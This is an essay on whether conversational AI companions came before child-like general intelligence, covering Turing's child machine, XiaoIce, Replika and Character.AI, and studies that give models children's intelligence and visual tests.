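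A sentence made famous by Terry Winograd in the early 1970s shows why people believed a child-like general mind had to come first: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. The difference comes from what readers know about councils and demonstrations. Other sentences depend on facts about ladders or jealousy. Because no one can predict which facts a conversation will need, a companion that can talk about anything would need common sense about every subject.

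The analogy is weaker than the name suggests. Mathematicians have proved that certain problems are NP-complete, but nobody has proved anything similar about language. The claim also concerns full understanding, and people often get by in conversation with much less, by guessing or by nodding and waiting for the next sentence. It was reasonable to suspect that a machine couldn't do this for long without being found out, but only conversations with much better machines could test that suspicion.

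### Bringing a machine up

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and longtime critic of AI research, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that common sense is largely know-how rather than a collection of facts. People acquire it by having bodies and needs and by growing up among other people. They don't consult a list to know how far to stand from a stranger or how firmly to hold an egg. If he is right, a project that writes down common sense one fact at a time will never finish, however many people work on it.

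Dreyfus meant this as a reason for pessimism about the AI of his day, but others had already treated a similar idea as a plan. In his 1950 paper, Turing wanted a quicker method than programming an adult mind by hand. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate the job might take about sixty people fifty years of steady work, even if none of it had to be discarded.

Turing's alternative was to split the job into writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. This resembles evolution but should be faster, because the experimenter can look for the cause of a weakness. The teacher would use rewards and punishments, but would also need a less emotional way to give instructions. Turing taught one child machine a few things, but he said his teaching method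 was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

Turing's child machine didn't need much of a body. It would have no legs and might not have eyes. In this respect he was closer to Wilks than to Dreyfus. He cited Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind as a small child, as evidence that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But in his plan good conversation comes at the end of an education, so the child machine would come before a machine fit to keep someone company. He also suggested that researchers might instead begin with an abstract activity like chess, and thought they should try both approaches.

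Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", proposed teaching a young artificial mind in a setting modelled on a human nursery. *AGI Preschool* (2009), which he wrote with Stephan Bugaj, describes a virtual world or a room with a robot, where the mind would play, build, draw and talk with teachers. A nursery suits this purpose because it calls for many different abilities, so a system that is good at only one would find it hard to do well. Virtual worlds of the time handled solid blocks much better than liquids or cloth, so Goertzel suggested adding many small beads, which can pour and pile up. The mud and plasticine that Sloman found missing from his own ladder scenarios would be similarly hard to simulate.

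Any such upbringing takes time and money. The roboticist Alan Winfield doubted that a machine would have long enough to develop adult-equivalent intelligence by 2029. He also knew of no very large project that was tackling the necessary problems together. He wrote that there had nearly been one, Robot Companions, which was shortlisted for ten years of European funding but didn't get it.

### Tong Tong

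The clearest current attempt to build an artificial child is Tong Tong, a program that controls a simulated little girl in a simulated home. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, directed by Song-Chun Zhu, presented it in January 2024. Zhu, who had worked on computer vision in the United States for many years, often contrasts parrots, which repeat what they have heard, with crows, which solve new problems from little experience. He wants AI to be more like the crow.

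Unlike most AI systems, which wait for an instruction, Tong Tong makes up its own tasks. It bases them on built-in values, which act as standing preferences about how things should be. If it prefers a tidy home and notices a crooked picture, it sets itself the task of straightening it. In the institute's demonstration, it fetches a stool when something is out of reach and finds a cloth to wipe up spilled milk. Fetching the stool roughly matches the early part of Sloman's ladder sequence, in which the child wants something high up and goes to get what it needs.

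The institute also has its own way of measuring progress. In *The Tong Test* (2024), Yujia Peng, Zhu and colleagues argued that a test of general intelligence should have no fixed list of tasks and take place where a system can act on objects and interact with people. In their view, the system should set its own tasks, understand causes and share human values. The test has five levels, which grade both abilities and values. The abilities cover vision, language, cognition, movement and learning. The values range from the system's own basic needs to the interests of others.

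In 2024 the institute compared Tong Tong to a child of three or four. In 2025 it presented a second version and put the age at about six. Both figures come from the institute, which also designed the program, the test and the virtual home, so they are hard to interpret, though not necessarily false. The builders of a simulated home decide which things can spill and how a spill behaves, while a real six-year-old has to deal with spills that nobody designed. A demonstration also can't show whether the program worked out for itself that it needed the stool or somebody had prepared it for that situation, which is the distinction Sloman's condition was about.

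An age score is also a single number of the kind he warned against. A program could score as a six-year-old because its vocabulary is excellent, even if it understands liquids only as well as a toddler does. Outside examiners would learn more by setting tasks that the developers had never seen, such as dealing with a ladder that has a loose rung.

### Whether a restricted companion would be good enough

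Someone can accept Sloman's point about porridge and still expect companions to come first, because developers could build companions that don't give such advice. According to Peltu and Wilks, some participants at the Oxford forum thought that being "fit for a purpose" was a good enough aim. *Artificial Conversational Companions*, a later analysis of what such systems need, similarly argues that a companion doesn't need all human mental abilities and that its builders should pick the ones its particular use requires.

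A companion that patiently helped old people put the events of their lives in order might be worth having even if it knew nothing about spoons or kitchens. Old people often have trouble with this, and Wilks said in a lecture published by Gresham College (2018) that computers can be surprisingly good at it. He imagined, for example, someone who knows that his brother's children were born after his own marriage and before his wife's death, but not in which order.

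The restricted companions that researchers built give the objection only partial support. One COMPANIONS prototype chatted with users about their day at work. In a demonstration, a user who had planned to attend a meeting says that he arrived late because of traffic. The program replies, "You have my sympathy. What happened next?" As *Artificial Conversational Companions* points out, a better reply would have been to ask whether he got to the meeting in time. Although the program was confined to a single subject, it still needed common sense about the consequences of being late. So restricting the subject reduces the number of facts a companion must know, but the companion must still connect them.

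The same analysis notes that most prototypes had a central task because their builders had to keep the subject narrow, although Wilks defines a Companion as having none. It also cites experiments in which forty people talked about their pictures to a companion operated by a hidden human. They got bored quite quickly. This doesn't fit well with the smaller trials in which Bradley and her colleagues found it easy to keep people chatting, and it suggests that a companion that keeps returning to one subject may bore people even if it has a human's common sense. When researchers asked old people what they would like a robot companion to do, the answers ranged from making the tea to doing the ironing.

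Sloman would probably have replied that he objected only to arbitrary restrictions. His notes recommend that every project write "negative scenarios", which describe things that people might expect of the system but that it will not do. The builders may leave these out for technical, ethical or commercial reasons, which they should state, because readers tend to assume that a system can do more than its description promises. A companion that openly offers only conversation about old photographs would meet this standard, but it would not be the companion that he thought some people needed. His notes give the example of a possible user of a child-like robot who has recently gone blind and hasn't yet learned to cope. Most of what that person wants to know is about physical objects within arm's reach.

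It is also difficult to keep a conversation within a companion's limits. The Oxford forum wanted a companion to be modest and realistic about its own capabilities, and a modest companion could refuse to advise on anything physical, but it would first have to notice that the subject had come up. Suppose a woman talking about her wedding photographs mentions that the album is on top of the wardrobe, so she'll stand on the wobbly chair to get it. She hasn't asked for advice. Sloman's five-year-old would tell her not to do it, while a companion that understood only weddings and relatives would probably ask who is in the pictures.

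## The view that general language models came first and companions were built on them

A companion of the 2020s would probably give better advice to the woman reaching for her wedding album. A language model playing a patient friend who loves old photographs will still usually suggest standing on something steadier than a wobbly chair, even though nobody wrote a rule about chairs. The model acquired its broad knowledge before anyone gave it a name or a character.

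This suggests a third answer, that developers first had a system that could handle many unrelated subjects and tasks, and then turned it into companions by adding a persona. On this view, breadth came before the successful companions, much as Sloman expected, but not through a child-like mind. The models learned mostly from text, without a child's physical experience of things like playing with mud or climbing a ladder.

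### The bitter lesson

The theoretical support comes from a short essay by a researcher known for his work on machines that learn by trial and error. Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods which can use more and more computation eventually beat methods that rely on what researchers know about a subject. He described a pattern that has four stages:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program.
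2. The program improves, which is satisfying.
3. Progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge starts to get in the way.
4. A simpler method overtakes it by searching or learning on a much larger scale.

Sutton attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. Available computing power grows vastly over the long run but seems fixed over the few years of a typical project, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way forward. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical programs beat those that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract.

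Sutton's lesson counts against both the Senior Companion's hand-written rules about families and the built-in knowledge of objects in McCarthy's well-designed child. Sutton argued that designers should build in only the means of learning about the world, not knowledge of things such as objects and space, because the world's complexity is endless.

But Sutton's essay better supports the claim that hand-built companions would lose than the claim that language models would replace them. It isn't about companions, doesn't predict which product will arrive first, and accepts that hand-built systems can lead for a while. Language models are also an awkward example of its lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation and nobody codes their knowledge by hand, but they get that knowledge from human writing, and Sutton wanted machines that discover things as people do, "not which contain what we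 have discovered".

### XiaoIce

A hand-built companion did lead for several years. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014 with the aim of forming long-term emotional connections with its users. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, claimed more than 660 million subscribed users in five countries. They also explained how the program chose a reply:

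1. It rewrites the message so that it makes sense by itself. In one conversation about a singer called Ashin, "I don't like him" becomes "I don't like Ashin".
2. A set of classifiers labels the topic, the user's intention, opinion and mood, and adds what the program knows about the user's age and interests. Another set of labels describes the reply it should look for, which must suit XiaoIce's persona, an affectionate 18-year-old girl with a sense of humour.
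3. A dialogue manager hands the message either to the general conversation module, called Core Chat, or to one of 230 skills. A photograph of food can trigger a skill for discussing food, and a very unhappy message can trigger one for comforting people.
4. Core Chat collects possible replies. Up to 400 come from a database of past conversations and up to 400 more from lectures and news articles. A neural network writes up to 20 new ones.
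5. A ranking program scores them all, and Core Chat picks at random from those above a certain score. If there are none, it falls back on a prepared line such as "let us talk about something else".

The ranking program learned from examples that people had graded from 0 to 2. For a user who had failed an exam, "Don't worry, try it next time" earned a 1. A reply saying that at least the user no longer had to wonder about passing earned a 2, because it was more likely to keep the conversation going.

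Much of XiaoIce's design resembles Yudkowsky's 1999 proposal, but with a far larger archive. By May 2018 the team had collected more than 30 billion pairs of remarks and replies from XiaoIce's conversations, and 70 per cent of its replies came from those past conversations. XiaoIce used machine learning for much of the matching that Yudkowsky had proposed doing with a parser and a database of facts.

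The neural network was the part most like a modern language model, but it performed worst on its own. On the same scale from 0 to 2, judges gave the network alone an average of 0.40, retrieval from the database alone 0.87, and the two together 1.09. They gave two-thirds of the network's replies a zero. Anyone choosing between the methods on these results in 2018 would have favored keeping the database.

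Zhou and colleagues measured success mainly by conversation turns per session, the average number of exchanges before the user leaves. XiaoIce averaged 23. They calculated the figure over one to six months because a bland question like "what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation but make people less likely to return. The figure still measures how long people stay, which may have little to do with whether they feel understood. In a test on the social network Weibo, the module for detecting moods had no significant effect on session length, while the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months.

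Jonathan Grudin (2023), in *ChatGPT and Chat History*, reports that the users who had the longest conversations with Zo, Microsoft's English-language counterpart to XiaoIce, tended to give up soonest. He suggested that this might be because Zo retained nothing from the previous day's conversation. Microsoft retired Zo after two and a half years.

XiaoIce could chat about almost anything, but its builders had to design most of its skills by hand, each for a particular situation. In that sense it was a narrow system, yet it kept a very large number of people company before general language models were good enough to do so. The third view can therefore be right only if it means that companions built on general language models replaced the older kind, not that companions had to wait for such models.

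### How Replika and Character.AI changed over

Replika went through that change as a single product. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, first made a program from the text messages of a close friend who had died, and found that strangers were surprisingly open with it. Replika followed in 2017. In a 2023 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, she said that about 90 per cent of the early product was scripts and retrieval from stored replies, and only 10 per cent came from models that generate text. By 2023 the generative share had reached 90 per cent.

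Denis Fedorenko's 2021 slides, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"), describe how Replika began testing GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 was a general language model that OpenAI offered as an online service. The engineers turned it into a conversation partner by giving it a sentence announcing a dialogue between two persons, followed by the conversation so far and the label for the next speaker. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, and the most natural continuation of this text was a reply.

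But the service cost money and the engineers could not experiment on the model, so they made their own from GPT-2, an older model that anyone could download. They trained it further on Twitter conversations, and then on the GPT-3 replies that Replika's users had upvoted. Their largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), less than a hundredth as many as the largest GPT-3. Fedorenko reported that the new model earned a higher share of upvotes than GPT-3 had.

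That result complicates the third view. The companion still started from a general model, but the smaller, less capable model made the better companion after training on what users liked. Upvotes measure one reply at a time, though, so a model can win them without being good company for a year. *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) still describes Replika as running on an adapted GPT-3 in 2023. The engineer's account is probably more accurate about 2021, but in both accounts Replika was built on a general language model.

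Character.AI used language models from the beginning. Fortune (2023) reported that one founder, Noam Shazeer, had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The other, Daniel De Freitas, had created the conversational system that became Google's LaMDA. The founders wanted an open-ended system that people could adapt however they liked. Users write the characters, so the same model can play a physicist in one conversation and an elf in the next.

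At first the company had to train its own general model before it could offer any characters. By August 2024 it no longer thought this necessary. In a statement quoted by Simon Willison (2024), a programmer and blogger, the company said that many more pretrained models had become available, and that using other companies' models alongside its own would free resources for the later training that makes its characters distinctive.

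Replika's users also discovered abilities that its developers had not planned. Kuyda said the company built nothing for erotic role-play and at first tried to prevent it, but the generative models could produce it anyway. Some users practised a foreign language with Replika. XiaoIce's engineers would have needed to write a new skill for many such uses. Replika's engineers instead had to curb unwanted abilities, and in early 2023 they restricted the role-play, which upset many users who had come to depend on it.

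### How a companion works in 2026

The details vary between companies, but a typical companion is made through two rounds of training, after which the software repeats a series of steps for each message. In the first round, called pretraining, a neural network processes a vast amount of text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and training adjusts its parameters so that the one that actually came next would have scored higher. Pretraining has nothing to do with companionship, but letters, novels and forum posts contain a lot of conversation, which is easier to predict for a system that has picked up how people usually react to things.

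In the second round, developers train the model on examples of good dialogue and on preferences. For instance, human raters compare two replies to the same message, and further training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. In Pioneers of AI's *Replika is building your next friend*, a late-2024 interview, Kuyda described a written "constitution" of what makes a good conversation and relationship, which guided the people who created Replika's training examples and was also included in the model's instructions.

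Suppose a user called Ruth says aloud the sentence that would have caused trouble for Yudkowsky's design, "I finally sold my mother's house."

1. **Speech recognition.** A speech model turns the sound into text. Some newer systems process the audio directly.
2. **Searching the store of facts.** The software keeps notes from earlier conversations. It converts Ruth's sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for notes with similar numbers. It finds that her mother died in March and that her brother Daniel wanted to keep the house. It leaves out a note about a headache in spring.
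3. **Assembling the input.** The software puts together one long text. It begins with the persona, perhaps "You are Sam, a warm and slightly dry old friend", then adds the two notes, the last part of the conversation and Ruth's new sentence.
4. **Generating the reply.** The model calculates probabilities for the next word, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model calculates again. The note about March makes words of sympathy more likely than congratulations on the price. The persona makes a short, plain sentence more likely than a paragraph of advice. The result might be, "That must feel strange, after the year you've had. How did Daniel take it?"
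5. **Checking and speaking.** A separate filter may look for dangerous content or signs that the user is at risk. Another model then turns the text into Sam's voice.
6. **Updating the store.** The software saves a new note that Ruth has sold the house, so that Sam doesn't ask next month whether it is still on the market.

The persona can also have its own store of facts. According to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*, a company profile on a conference website, Character.AI introduced Lorebook in 2026, a feature that lets people attach places, history and a backstory to a character. Relevant parts carry over from one chat to the next.

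Choosing which notes to use is harder than the example suggests, because Ruth never asked about Daniel. Kuyda said that the ordinary search method works best for direct questions, and that a companion also needs a process that keeps checking which facts would be worth mentioning. Developers still design that process, the filters and the persona by hand. They no longer write rules about mothers and houses, but they still build quite a lot of engineering like XiaoIce's around the model.

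A more capable model isn't always an improvement for the user. Kuyda said that when Replika upgraded its models abruptly, people felt they had lost their partner. She compared it to waking up with a husband who was five times smarter and wanting the old one back. Replika responded by letting users return to earlier versions.

### Who talks to them

Wilks had expected old people to be the main market. Replika has users in their sixties and seventies, including many widowers, but Kuyda said in 2023 that the biggest group was aged 18 to 25. She also said that perhaps 40 per cent of users wanted a romantic partner. Users typically opened the app a couple of times a day and had one long conversation before going to sleep. By late 2024 more than 30 million people had signed up, though that figure includes people who tried it once and left.

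Regular users of Replika tend to speak well of it. Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 82 of them in early 2023, and they rated its effect on their social interactions at an average of 5.16 on a scale from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful). The researchers recruited them largely through an online forum for Replika users, where people who had disliked it and left were unlikely to be. The survey is therefore better evidence that some people value these relationships than of how the relationships affect them. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit organisation, 72 per cent of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once, and about half used one regularly.

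Companionship is a small share of how people use general assistants. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT found that 1.9 per cent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 per cent were games and role-play. Anthropic reported the same year that 2.9 per cent of conversations with its assistant, Claude, involved emotional support, advice or companionship. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent of conversations.

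A small share of ChatGPT's messages can still outnumber all the messages on a companion app. People were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, so 1.9 per cent is around 340 million. Replika handled somewhat more than 70 million a week in 2021. Many of the ChatGPT messages were probably requests for advice about a boyfriend or a boss, from people who weren't necessarily looking for a companion. But the same model can give advice and provide companionship, so it is hard to separate the two uses by product. Most people use these systems for something else, which fits the view that companionship is one use of a general system.

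### Whether a language model is really general

Someone could accept this history and still deny that anything general came first. They could argue that a language model is a narrow system whose only task, predicting text, happens to involve many subjects. Companions would then still have arrived before general minds.

The objection is mistaken because a model that works by calculating the next word can still have many uses. The same mechanism produces both Sam's condolences and a translation. Kuyda, who is not a native English speaker, used ChatGPT mostly to turn her rough drafts into polished business emails, a task that has little in common with comforting Ruth. Current models also solve mathematical problems, describe photographs and operate other software, a range that no narrow system has. XiaoIce needed a separate skill for many kinds of task, while a language model often needs only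 a description of what the user wants.

Being willing to talk about anything is a much weaker kind of breadth. Grudin puts ELIZA, Replika and ChatGPT in one category, labelled "AGIs, or 'virtual companions'", because they all take on any topic and can keep a conversation going. ELIZA would respond to a remark about a house sale as readily as ChatGPT does, but unlike ChatGPT, it couldn't draft a letter to the buyer's solicitor.

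The objection is partly right. A model that performs a new task may have been trained on text containing something very similar, so Chollet's criticism of benchmarks applies here too. That is a good reason not to conclude that the model can learn as a child does, but the third view requires only that the model was broad before developers made it into a companion.

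## The view that machine abilities do not follow the order of child development

The three answers so far treat a child's mind as a single stage that machines reach either before or after they become good company. People who give the fourth answer doubt that machines pass through any such stage. Children acquire their abilities in a fairly regular order, and the abilities grow together. A girl who can multiply has for years been able to recognise her own shoes, follow a ball that rolls behind the sofa and remember what happened yesterday, but a machine can multiply without being able to do any of these things. On this view, "child-level" is a label for dozens of separate abilities that machines may acquire decades apart, some of them later than the adult skills that follow them in people. The question of which comes first may then have no single answer.

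Researchers can test this view by giving a machine tests made for children. If machines developed as children do, the machine would appear to be about the same age on every test, but otherwise its apparent age should vary from test to test.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known version of this view in 1988. He observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Rodney Brooks, Marvin Minsky and others made the same observation in the 1980s, and it became known as Moravec's paradox.

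Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has been improving animals' ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. People find reasoning hard because it has had so little time to evolve, and it may not take much computation. Minsky added that we are "least aware of what our minds do best". An engineer can program a machine to do long division by writing down the steps she follows, but she doesn't know what steps she follows to recognise her mother.

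These two explanations make different predictions. If a skill's evolutionary age makes it hard to build, recognising faces should still be beyond machines, yet ordinary phones do it. If a skill is hard to build because nobody can write it down, the difficulty should mostly disappear once machines learn from examples, provided there are enough of them. The internet has billions of photographs of faces but very few records of how hard a child's fingers press on a wet cup. The second explanation fits the machines of the 2020s better. It also suggests why language models' abilities are so uneven, since people write at length about tax law but hardly ever about how to step over a toy.

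Moravec's observation undermines the assumption that a child-like mind must be easier to build than an adult one because a child knows less. Turing relied on something like this assumption when he proposed building the child's mind first.

### Gopnik on imitation and exploration

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has a different reason for thinking that language models don't develop as children do. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2024), she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy argue that a language model is, like writing, printing and libraries, a technology for passing on what people have already worked out. A model succeeds by reproducing what people write, which doesn't require it to find out whether any of it is true. Small children have to find things out by acting on the world, seeing what happens and changing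 their minds, and this is how they discover causes that nobody has told them about.

In one of their experiments, children, adults and language models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot, which they don't but which has a round base they can trace. Children and adults chose the teapot more reliably than the language models did.

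One reply is that developers no longer train models by imitation alone. They also give models problems whose answers a computer can check, let the model attempt each one many times, and reinforce whatever led to a correct answer. This training doesn't reinforce a common mistake, however often it appears in the training text. Programs that learned board games by playing against themselves found good moves that no human had taught them. So a machine can go beyond what people have written, and Gopnik and her colleagues left room for this by ending their paper's title with "(yet)".

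The reply answers the claim about imitation better than the claim about exploration. People still choose the model's problems and supply the means of checking its answers. A baby who repeatedly drops a spoon from a high chair has chosen her own experiment, and no one has told her what counts as a result. But Gopnik's argument is also weak as a prediction. We can't use it to tell which tasks will remain difficult, because a model may get the right answer about teapots by reading about them. It implies only that the model and the child will reach their answers differently, which a test score doesn't measure.

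### Six models and a children's intelligence test

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, gave six models a test of the right kind, though for another purpose. They wanted to know whether an AI tutor could adjust its thinking to the age of its pupil. They modelled ten subtests on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a standard test, without copying its protected questions. The agents worked through them in a web browser, clicking and typing as a person would. The subtests cover four areas:

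- Verbal knowledge: explaining what two things have in common, defining words, and answering questions about everyday social rules.
- Perceptual reasoning: rebuilding a pattern from blocks, choosing pictures that belong together, and completing a grid of shapes.
- Working memory: repeating strings of digits, and putting jumbled letters and numbers in order.
- Processing speed: copying symbols from a key and searching for a symbol, both against the clock.

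The study doesn't assign a mental age to any model. The researchers told each agent to act as if it were 7, 10, 13 or 16, and then converted its raw score with the norms for children of that age. The average child of each age gets 100, and the standard deviation is 15. Pairs of human raters, who didn't know which model they were marking, scored the open-ended answers, and a third person settled disagreements. These are the results for agents that had simply been told to act as seven-year-olds, converted from deviations to the usual scale:

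| Model | Verbal | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | Speed | Full scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 180 | 180 | 70 | 79 | 131 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 180 | 180 | 68 | 56 | 124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 | 180 | 108 | 71 | 116 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 131 | 155 | 74 | 49 | 102 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 180 | 92 | 56 | 102 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 102 | 180 | 64 | 52 | 93 |

A score of 180 is more than five standard deviations above the average, so it is best read as above the range the test can measure. GPT-5.4 scores above that range in two areas and two standard deviations below the average seven-year-old in a third. In a real child, those results would probably suggest a marking error. The two Qwen models have the same full-scale score of 102, although one scores 32 points higher than the other on verbal knowledge and 18 points lower on perceptual reasoning.

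The fourth view predicts this scatter, but some of it has more ordinary causes. The speed scores include the time a model's answer takes to travel over the internet. Perfect recall of digits is easy for a program that can keep the whole string in its input. Every agent had also been told to act a certain age, so a poor answer might reflect the role rather than the model's ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 12 per cent of the vocabulary marks when it was told to act 7, 79 per cent at 10, 75 per cent at 13 and 24 per cent at 16, whereas a child's vocabulary grows with age. Since each subtest stops after a fixed number of failures in a row, a few odd answers may have lost the model most of its marks. The researchers ran each test only once per setting, so they can't tell how much the scores would vary.

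The low scores in perceptual reasoning are harder to explain away, because the agents received a list of the clickable items on each page so that they wouldn't fail merely by clicking in the wrong place. In the block task, all six agents scored 15 per cent or less at every age.

Shen and colleagues then tried to make the agents match their assigned ages more closely. They analysed recordings and writing by children aged 6 to 17 and used the results to write instructions that limited vocabulary, memory and depth of reasoning. When the researchers only named an age, GPT-5.4's total fell from 53 per cent at age 7 to 46 at 13, then rose to 52 at 16. With the detailed instructions, it rose steadily from 41 to 50. Most of the change was in language. GPT-5.4 still remembered almost every digit when playing a seven-year-old, though Gemini 3.1 Pro forgot more in its younger roles. A model can therefore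 talk like a seven-year-old without having a seven-year-old's mix of strengths and weaknesses. This matters for claims such as the Beijing institute's that Tong Tong is about six, because a six-year-old's manner is one of the easiest things to imitate convincingly.

### BabyVision

The Wechsler norms start at six, at the top of the age range for a child-like mind. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested younger children on visual puzzles that need very little language. The set has 388 puzzles of 22 types. In one type, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three bins, and the task is to match each item to its bin. Others involve counting the blocks in a pile with some of them hidden, finding the piece that fits a gap, or working out which shape comes next. The researchers kept a puzzle only if two experts independently agreed on the answer.

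Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, got 94.1 per cent right. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model, got 49.7 per cent. GPT-5.2 got 34.4 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus got 14.2 per cent.

The children took a shorter version with 20 puzzles in one 45-minute class period. They all came from one school, with 20 children in each of four age groups. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* puts the scores in the researchers' chart at about 40 per cent for three-year-olds, 65 for six-year-olds and 88 for twelve-year-olds. On the same 20 puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 45 per cent and GPT-5.2 about 20.

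Chen and colleagues write that three-year-olds can solve such tasks "effortlessly", but on these figures the three-year-olds got more than half wrong. Twenty children and twenty puzzles are also too few to draw much from the difference between 40 and 45 per cent. The gap between Gemini and the six-year-olds is more convincing. At the beginning of 2026, the best model's visual ability was loosely comparable to that of a child between three and six, yet Chen and colleagues report that models of the same generation scored above 90 per cent on college-level questions that come with pictures.

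Even within vision, no single age describes a model well. Gemini scored 83 per cent on one kind of line-tracing puzzle and 13 per cent on another. It scored 21 per cent on counting blocks, a task every adult did perfectly. Doubao 1.8, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 70 per cent on patterns that rotate and under 3 per cent on connecting lines.

The researchers think that models fail because they turn the picture into words and then reason about the words. In the bins puzzle, Gemini described the route of a line (left, down, along the bottom) and switched to a different line where two of them crossed. A person follows the line by eye. The researchers also tried models that generate images, which could draw the route instead of describing it. The best of these got 18.3 per cent of 280 adapted puzzles right, and none solved a single maze. The scores aren't directly comparable,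 but they make it unlikely that the models could see the answers and only had trouble putting them into words.

Later scores are much higher. *ResVision* (2026) reports results for four models, including Kimi-K3, with and without a new method of resizing pictures and inspecting their details:

| Type of puzzle | Models alone | With the new method | Adults in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|
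| Patterns | 64% | 90% | 98% |
| Fine differences | 42% | 78% | 92% |
| Space | 40% | 68% | 95% |
| Following lines and paths | 40% | 51% | 95% |

The average, weighted by the number of puzzles, rises from 44 to about 72 per cent. The models are the same in both columns, so much of what looked like a missing ability came from how the pictures were presented to them. No children took the full set, so 72 per cent cannot be converted into an age. But the models have not improved in the order that children do. They are now close to adults on patterns but still miss about half of the puzzles that require following a line.

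### Ten abilities and one total

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar unevenness when they compared models with adults. Their test uses a list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over a century by finding which test scores rise and fall together across people. Kevin McGrew, who combined the two older models in the theory's name, co-wrote the paper.

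The test scores ten abilities out of 10 points each and adds up the scores. Each ability's points are divided among its parts. Reasoning about new problems, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for finding a general rule, 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-5 gets 7 of these 10 points, losing 2 on finding a general rule and 1 on adapting.

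The table gives published scores for two models and invented scores for a hypothetical system with the same total as GPT-5 but a more childlike profile.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Invented child-like system |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 6 |
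| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **57** |

The two 57-point systems would rank equally by total score, but they have different abilities. Suppose a widow asks each for help with her tax return. GPT-5 can do the return, but without a separate store of notes it will have forgotten by the next day that her husband died. The invented system will remember his death and notice that she has been crying, but it will be unable to read the form.

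In 2023, GPT-4 already scored full marks for common sense, on questions such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, but none for vision. A child has experience of dropping things long before they can describe what would happen to the bottle.

The total also depends on choices that the psychological theory doesn't settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that researchers decide the weights, how to adapt human tests for machines and how to add up the scores. They also decide which abilities to include. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition leaves out six physical or sensory abilities that McGrew had included, among them touch, smell and the sense of one's own movement. If all six counted equally and GPT-5 scored zero on each, its total would fall from 57 to about 36 per cent. Hendrycks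 and colleagues left out physical skills on purpose because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. That is reasonable for comparing a model with an adult doing desk work, but it removes much of what Moravec thought was difficult from a comparison with a toddler.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* came out in late 2026 but still uses the October 2025 scores for its frontier model. Models have since improved, in vision in particular, so those scores are a poor guide to what current models can do in any one area, though they remain a good example of how uneven a very capable model can be.

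A deeper problem is that a machine's total score can be a poor guide to its individual abilities. A total makes sense for people because someone who is good at one part of an intelligence test is usually fairly good at the others, so the total predicts something about each. A child's mental age works the same way. But the total for a machine with 10 points in mathematics and none in memory doesn't predict either score.

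### Ordering machines by their weakest ability

One can still rank machines with such uneven abilities by their weakest ability instead of their total score. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this when they compare a mind to an engine, whose worst part limits its power. They note that a system could score 90 per cent overall while scoring zero on memory storage, and would then have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

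Taken literally, the rule is too crude. It ranks GPT-4 and GPT-5 as equals because both score zero for memory storage, although GPT-5's total is twice GPT-4's. If smell were on the list, nearly every machine ever built would tie for the lowest rank. The rule also leads to the absurd conclusion that Helen Keller, whom Turing cited, had no general mind, since she would have scored zero for both vision and hearing.

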